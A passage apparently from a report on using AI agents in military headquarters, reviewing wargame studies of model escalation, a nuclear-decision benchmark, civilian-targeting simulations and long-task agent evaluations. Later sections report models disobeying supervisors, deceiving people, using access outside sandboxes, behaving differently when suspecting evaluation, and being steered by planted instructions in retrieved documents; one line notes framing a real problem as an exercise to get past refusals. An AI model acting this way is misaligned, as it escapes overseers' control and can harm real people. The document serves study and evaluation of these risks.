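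An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning planning staffs to three groups. The first would plan without an agent. The second would have an agent and the same number of problems as the first, so that it could use the time saved for checking. The third would have the agent and twice as many problems. The officers would work in their own specialties, with their usual data and systems, which would avoid the main weakness of DASH 3.

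The organisers would then plant errors, such as an old report about mines, trucks counted as ready while they wait for parts, or a weapon that cannot see through cloud. In some problems the agent would leave out a good option, to test for the omissions that the West Point study could not measure. The organisers would time each plan from the arrival of the raw data to the commander's signature, including time spent cleaning spreadsheets. Graders who did not know which group had written a plan would count the planted errors that remained in it and the sound recommendations that officers had rejected.

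If the second group finished sooner than the first and its plans contained no more errors, speed and careful checking would be compatible, at least for that kind of work. If only the third group's error rate rose, commanders would have good reason to limit how much an agent may send to each reviewer. If the second group also missed more errors despite having time to spare, the likely cause would be over-reliance on the agent, and more time would not fix it. The Pentagon would then have to question whether a competent person can supervise the system, as many test plans assume.

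The trial need not be very large. To distinguish a 75% detection rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standards, each group would need about 55 planted errors. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because each officer tends to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, each group would have to review about 1,100 recommendations, which is fewer than five shifts like the first one in the example.

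Rare errors make testing harder. If the agent were wrong only once in 200 recommendations, the same test would need 11,000 recommendations, or about 46 shifts. Organisers could shorten the trial by planting errors more often than a good agent would make them, but officers who keep finding mistakes will stay alert. Such a trial would probably overstate how many errors officers catch after months with software that is nearly always right.

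## Simulations in which models make the command decisions

Trials with officers are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead give a language model the part of a national leader or an adviser, describe a crisis and record what it decides. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that hundreds of games can be run in hours with AI players, while dozens of games with people take months. It is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the model and how much from the rules of the game.

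### How a simulated crisis works

The model reads a briefing on which country it represents, what is at stake and what has happened so far. It then picks from a list of actions, which might range from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack. Fixed rules or a second language model determines the consequences. In a multi-turn simulation the model sees those consequences and chooses again, while in a single-question test it chooses once. The researchers rank the actions by severity so they can score the choices and compare models.

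*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later work. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the governments of invented countries over 14 turns. All five escalated at some stage, often suddenly, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US-China crisis to 107 national-security experts and to models playing the same roles. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario. Later studies have found stronger evidence for this sensitivity to details than for the aggression, which appears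 in some games and almost vanishes in others.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, is one of the most detailed studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

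The players chose from a 30-step escalation ladder, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight steps are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they started, and 11 cover diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure. Each step has a score, and the nuclear steps begin at 125, where a government announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. A strike on a military target scores 450, a threat against major cities 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the steps without the scores.

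In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then produced a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what it intended to do, and the action could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time and learned afterwards what the other had signalled and done.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic strike in 76%. The only game without tactical nuclear use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns. The percentages in the table are lower because they are shares of the 14 sides each model played.

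| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure has caused some confusion because two results share it. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it in its title for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a much milder act than using a weapon.

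No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once its actions passed a score of 200, it usually did something more forceful than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than it had announced even at low levels of conflict. The game had separate channels for signals and actions, and the target was an enemy, whom human commanders also try to deceive, so these results do not show that a staff agent will deceive its own commander.

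The models' descriptions of their choices are more relevant to a headquarters. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes and called the move "controlled" and "strictly limited". An officer skimming a list of options could easily notice those words more than the action they describe.

#### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had time limits of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended earlier, when one side gained a decisive lead. If neither side had one by the deadline, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's median highest step rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only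 two of six with a deadline, having learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training made it prefer restraint, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame that preference. He sensibly concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure should also be tested under it. But he did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of each scenario. In one deadline scenario, players were told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons in that game may have been following its briefing.

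Staff officers attach deadlines to nearly everything they ask for, so the effect of deadlines should be tested more cleanly. A headquarters could give an agent the same supply problem with a one-hour deadline and with a one-day deadline, and compare the risks it accepts.

#### The rules of the game

The scoring gave territory to the side that took the more forceful action in a turn, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A strategic threat had its full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models did not have access to the scoring formula, but they could learn from the territory balance which moves worked.

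Accidents also increased escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of moving it one to three steps higher, to represent a misunderstanding or an unauthorised launch. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the software raised. A critical LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that the game then ended, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the accident. Payne explains this in his main text, though some of his footnotes still say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. His totals include those two wars because they count what happened rather than what the models chose, and some of the tactical strikes may also have begun as accidents.

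League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer the most direct challenge to Payne's results. They had models run two nuclear powers with an old border dispute during a crisis, and let the models write their own moves and set their own goals. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the objective drives escalation, rather than the model. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the lack of set goals or the freedom to write moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

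If they are right, a headquarters still has reason to worry, because commanders always give their staffs an objective, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is close to what a real order might say. Real orders also come with limits, such as which weapons a unit may use and whose permission it needs. An obvious next experiment would be to give a model the same objective with and without those limits.

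Another worry is that the models were copying history. Payne's two leaders are thinly disguised versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the briefing describes one of them as unpredictable. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that copying the Cold War should have produced caution. The first point is stronger, because the three models faced the same rules and briefings, which therefore can't explain why one escalated steadily while another held back. However, each model played 14 sides, so the exact size of those differences is uncertain.

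### Asking the same question five times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues, has 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added or removed a few sentences of pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

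In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and almost all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

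The result that matters most to a staff is that the models were inconsistent when asked the same question repeatedly. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear course in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers agree | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
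| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A headquarters would normally ask a model only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model facing a particular problem recommends a conventional threat 80% of the time and a nuclear threat 20% of the time. A staff that asks once has a one-in-five chance of receiving the nuclear threat, with a fluent explanation and no hint that the other answer was four times as likely. Two headquarters that ask separately will get conflicting advice 32% of the time, and each may assume that the other has different intelligence. Even asking five times would not always reveal the variation, because this model would give five matching answers about a third of the time.

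Human advisers also disagree, perhaps more often, though the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. But when two officers disagree in a planning meeting, the commander can hear both and ask why. A commander who gets a single answer from a model can't see the disagreement. The problem may be larger for a planning agent, because it makes many such choices in sequence and testers have to deal with the accumulated variation.

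Part of the disagreement comes from the test itself. The researchers shuffled the order of the five courses of action each time and used a setting that lets a model vary its wording and choices. The order made little difference in the escalation scenarios. A headquarters could turn that setting down to get the same answer more often, but this would only make the model favor one option in a close decision and hide from the staff that it was close.

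A model can also be consistent without having good judgment. Gemini gave the steadiest answers and recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. League and Dawson similarly argue that repeated runs measure a model's bias more precisely but do not reveal that it is a bias. Researchers need to compare the model with something outside it to find that out.

#### Which country is asking

The country the models were deciding for affected their answers more than added pressure did. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear courses made up 31% of choices for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike changed any model's share by at most eight percentage points.

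Some of the differences between countries may reflect actual policy, so Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and a quarter of the answers for China in a sample the researchers read closely mentioned that pledge.

The pattern matters when a staff uses a model to play the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent. Automated wargaming is also one of Thunderforge's purposes. If a model makes nuclear threats three times as often when playing North Korea as when playing the United States, planners need to know whether the difference reflects North Korea itself or only what people write about it.

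Language can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same crisis up to its tenth round and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied headquarters that use the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice from the same facts.

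#### Who built the benchmark

Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, which sells military planning software, and the other three work for the think tank CSIS. Jensen also co-wrote CSIS's argument for smaller staffs with a Scale AI employee. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, Scale AI says that AI should not make nuclear decisions and should support human judgment.

Scale AI benefits if military buyers believe that models need expert testing, and also if they believe that tested models are good enough to buy. The finding that models give unstable advice could discourage buyers, which makes it more credible. The scenarios, prompts and answers are public, so others can check the totals. But the researchers tested general-purpose models, not the company's own planning products. They warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently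 and needs separate testing.

### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the choice of targets in a conventional air war, which is closer to most staffs' daily work than nuclear decisions are. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 30 simulations each, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In every simulation, one model ran six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country took up to three actions a turn.

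Drinkall used four measures. The first counts strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. He treats any such strike as a breach of the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets. The second counts strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a port or a power station, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances. The third and fourth are based on expected civilian casualties. Drinkall scored each kind of civilian or dual-use target by averaging the civilian casualties from three recent attacks on similar places, which gave a bridge 5 and a hospital 210. The third measure is the average score of each model's strikes, and the fourth is the score of the worst strike in each simulation.

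| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Average expected casualties, turns 1–4 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| Average expected casualties, turns 10–14 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

Results differed more between models than between regions. In the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Expected casualties per strike rose during the simulations for every model. A single question about a target would not have revealed that increase, so Drinkall has a good case for testing models over many turns.

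Each simulation involved 252 actions, because six countries took three actions in each of 14 turns. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, so a program choosing at random would have made about 42 such strikes per simulation. Even Llama made fewer than four. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but doing better than chance is not a legal defence, because a single deliberate attack on a hospital is a crime.

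The list of actions is the study's main weakness. Half of its options were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. No competent staff would put a refugee camp on a list of options. The simulation tests whether a model rejects a target labelled as civilian. At Minab the database listed a school as a military site, so a model could score perfectly on Drinkall's test and still recommend the strike there.

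Jensen and colleagues tried to measure how much a fixed list of answers distorts their benchmark's results. They repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra answer, and models chose it in 19% of escalation cases and 39% of the others. Most of the alternatives the models wrote were close to a listed answer, often with an added condition. Eight of the 40 moved towards restraint or cooperation, and four towards more force. This is somewhat reassuring about the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, but not about a list with as many strike options as Drinkall's.

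Drinkall's simulations have a second problem, which Matlin (2026) calls "escalation-through-adjudication" in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*. When a language model also describes the results of each move, its wording determines what happens in the game. Drinkall used a model to summarise every turn for the players, as Rivera and colleagues had done. If those summaries grew more dramatic, they may explain part of the rise in casualties. This problem affects Payne's results less, because his simulations used fixed rules to calculate territory and losses.

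Drinkall notes that Scale AI built Defense Llama, a product for drafting courses of action, by retraining Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 is an earlier version of the model that did worst in his study. The retraining may have corrected the tendency, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions behave. A buyer could test whether it did by running his simulations on Defense Llama.

#### Choices nobody asked for

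A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues is more relevant to minimal oversight because the models had a supervisor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in the study's simulations, 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations and that stronger reasoning often made the behaviour more likely.

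That last finding weakens the hope that the problem will disappear as models get smarter. The study is good evidence that a model can disobey an order without anyone prompting it to. A rate of disobedience from such simulations would be much less useful to a headquarters, because researchers looking for rare behaviour design their scenarios to bring it out.

Fictional stakes weaken this study more than the others. Disobeying a supervisor in a story harms nobody, and a model may treat the scene as fiction that should be dramatic. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore exaggerate what a model would do if it believed the situation was real. But an officer who calls a real problem an exercise, perhaps only to get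 past a refusal, could get the same behaviour with real consequences.

### From playing a leader to advising one

In Payne's games the model plays the head of government, and its choices take effect. No armed force proposes that arrangement, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. An agent on a staff only advises, so the difference in roles is a more serious objection to Payne's study than to the benchmark, where the model recommends a course of action for someone else to choose.

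GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results give a rough idea of how much the format matters. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons on nine of the 14 sides it played. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers. Adding the sentences about survival and a possible strike raised its share of nuclear courses of action, including threats, by only about four percentage points.

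Some of the gap comes from the number of turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use in each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest must come from other differences between the two tests, such as the scoring, the accidents, the deadlines, the opponent's moves and the power to act. The 95% figure therefore mostly reflects the design of the game rather than what models advise.

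A model that only gives advice can still do harm. Jensen and colleagues argue that models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even where a person makes every decision. If a model includes a nuclear threat in one in five of its lists of options, leaders may come to see such threats as ordinary. A commander who rejects every reckless option could also be worse off if those options replaced better ones. None of these simulations includes a human commander, so they cannot show how often people would accept the advice. The West Point study measured something similar, but only for a much simpler task.

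The lack of a human comparison is most damaging to the benchmark, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. It is unclear how alarming a nuclear threat in 23% of answers is, because experienced officials might choose one in 10% or 40% of the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues left a human comparison to future work because experts disagree sharply, so a fair one would need a large and varied group.

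Other researchers have started to compare models' decisions with human ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models the same briefings and options as crisis exercises designed for training people, and measured how often the models' choices matched the human ones. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of eight models in a fictional dispute over Greenland, compares their moves with records of real territorial crises between 1945 and 2015. Neither comparison settles what a model should do. People in an exercise know it is an exercise, and the historical record contains no nuclear war between great powers. Payne suggests that the long absence of nuclear use may partly reflect luck, in which case history would make human leaders look more restrained than they are.

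### Newer models

Most of these results describe models that have since been replaced. The problem is greatest for Rivera and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, now several generations old, and next greatest for Drinkall. Even Payne's three models and the benchmark's eight have successors. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so a command that meets that deadline will rarely use one that researchers have already studied in this way.

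There are few tests of models released since mid-2026, and they are less thorough than tests of earlier models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a November test in which current models, including GPT-6 Astra, usually complied when asked to find targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a small, informal test run in the same month. Fitoussi told each model that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians, and that destroying the battery would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. When he had it play the United States against China, it struck in ten of 12 runs, and in none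 of 12 with the roles reversed.

These results come from a personal blog, with a few dozen runs for each case, so they are best treated as a lead to follow up. But they fit the benchmark's finding that the names of the countries change the advice, and they suggest that the problem has not disappeared with newer models. Fitoussi reports that the pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, two other Claude models, so a result for one model may reveal little about another from the same company.

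Matlin argues that simulations like these can expose failures but cannot show that a model is safe enough to influence plans or policy. That limit is fair, but the simulations can still help a command compare models. Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have published their prompts. A command about to install a new model could run both on it well within the 30 days and compare the results with those of the model it is replacing. A large difference would not show which model gives better advice, but the staff would know before relying on the new model that it behaves differently from the old one.

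## How frontier agents behave on long tasks with little supervision

Armed forces have published very few tests of agents on long tasks, so most of the evidence comes from civilian tests of the same model families. In the crisis simulations, a model read a briefing and chose one move at a time, but a staff agent may take hundreds of steps before an officer sees any of its work. A headquarters needs to know whether the agent can do the job and whether it will stay within its permissions while doing it.

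### Task length and the 50% mark

The best-known measure of ability on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. An agent then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time, and the agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would fail about half the tasks that take a person a working week. The horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, and when the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

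*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure", presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November. METR had earlier said its tasks at the time could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, but the new version includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, whereas METR (2026) found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

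The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) extended METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

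In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. An officer who delegates only five-minute tasks may therefore gain less safety than expected.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), a military author who runs dozens of agents at home recommends ignoring METR's headline number and reading its results task by task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols wants commanders to certify agents for particular missions, as they do people. That is sensible, but a soldier who passes a hard test can nearly always do the easy version, and his example shows that an agent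 may not. Certifying an agent for one task therefore gives commanders less confidence about its next task than certifying a soldier would.

METR's tasks are also tidier than staff work. Most involve software, each has clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR timed people who were new to the project, so an experienced officer might need only two days for a "one-week" task.

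Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and real office work using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because he inferred some of the task lengths from other benchmarks, but even if they are ten times too high, agents manage much shorter tasks in real offices than on METR's chart.

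Frontier agents seem weakest at judgment. In November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Military planning staffs make both kinds of choice every day, usually without a known correct answer to check against.

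### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including research design, short reports and the analysis of data centres. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, an arrangement close to one in which an officer approves a finished product.

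*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who compared only benchmarks would have missed the difference in the quality of their work.

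The result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The best score also rose by 17 points in about a month, though the scores are comparable only if Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same. An armed force that treats these results as a permanent limit could be wrong within a year.

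In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A planning staff's agent could make a similar mistake if it queried a supply database with the wrong unit code and reported a shortage that did not exist.

Organisational rules make the work harder still. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Each agent had to follow an employer's rules without constant direction while its duties changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. Because results vary so much between models, a command needs to know which model its agents run on.

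### How errors build up

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail often on long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. It would then finish a 50-step task correctly 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step task correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

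| Chance of a correct result | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 61% | 37% |
| A check at each step finds and repairs 80% of errors | 90% | 82% |
| Up to three full attempts, with a reliable way to spot a correct one | 94% | 75% |

Steps in a real task depend on each other because each output becomes the next input. Richard and colleagues point out that this changes what testers can conclude from repeated trials. Errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent might misunderstand the task at the start of 5% of its runs and get a fifth of the steps in those runs wrong, but make no mistakes in the other 95%. Its average error rate per step would be 1%, but it would complete 95% of its 100-step tasks correctly, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

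That helps on the average task, but it makes failures harder to notice. When every later step is consistent with the same wrong assumption, the finished plan may contain no contradiction for an officer to find. In the river-crossing example, once the agent wrongly treats the ford as mined, its routes, timings and fuel estimates all agree with one another.

Checking therefore helps most when it brings in new information. If the agent queries the same database again, it will get the same old report of mines, whereas a call to the engineers could reveal that they have cleared the ford. A second copy of the model is a weaker check than a person with other sources, because it may make the same mistake. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them worse reviewers.

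Retrying has a similar limit. METR looked at how GPT-5, now an old model, performed on tasks close to its time horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, five attempts at each task raise the overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%. If each attempt at any task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would raise it to 97%. Someone also has to recognise the correct attempt, which is hard with a plan that nobody has carried out yet. And if the agent has already moved helicopters, retrying doesn't recover the hours they spent in the wrong place.

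### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent skilled enough for a task may still use access that nobody gave it. Anthropic tests for this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

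The rate fell sharply within months. Neither figure applies to ordinary work, because few offices leave their agents in a weakened sandbox. But 3.1% would be high for software with access to a headquarters' systems. An agent that met 100 comparable situations in a week would step outside its permissions about three times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covered four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computers during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found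 nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a more worrying result with Mythos 5. The institute deliberately left internet access on and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. As in the other four incidents, the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were switched off.

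*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's report of a breach of its research infrastructure on 19 July, also during a security evaluation. All these models were working on hacking tasks, and an agent writing a supply plan has much less reason to break into anything. The four Claude incidents are still a warning for armed forces, which often run exercises on the same systems they would use in war, because an agent told it is in an exercise may treat live systems as part of the exercise.

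Newer models behave better in such tests, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the cause is improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The 3.1% is a better guide to behavior in the field if training is the cause, because good conduct that depends on suspecting an evaluation may not last outside the laboratory.

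OpenAI tested frontier models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and says that GPT-6 Astra caused the fewest misaligned outcomes. OpenAI sells Astra, so a military buyer would want someone else to repeat the comparison.

METR's October review of Anthropic's safety case is the nearest thing to an outside opinion on the overall risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication,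 though METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

The basis for their agreement matters more to an armed force than the rating does. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for safety weakens with each more capable successor. The rating also covers only catastrophic harm, so it could be accurate even if the model gave a brigade the wrong fuel estimate every week.

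### Planted instructions

An agent can also do the wrong thing because someone outside the headquarters told it to. A language model receives both its orders and the documents it retrieves as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which sentences it should obey and which it should only read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent is likely to retrieve, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it.

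A company can reduce the danger by letting its agents read only trusted sources, but an intelligence staff can't, because its job is to read what the enemy writes. Agents such as those in Agent Network would scan databases containing captured documents, intercepted messages and social media posts, and the enemy knows that someone will collect this material. Richard and colleagues treat manipulation by an adversary as a normal condition of command and control.

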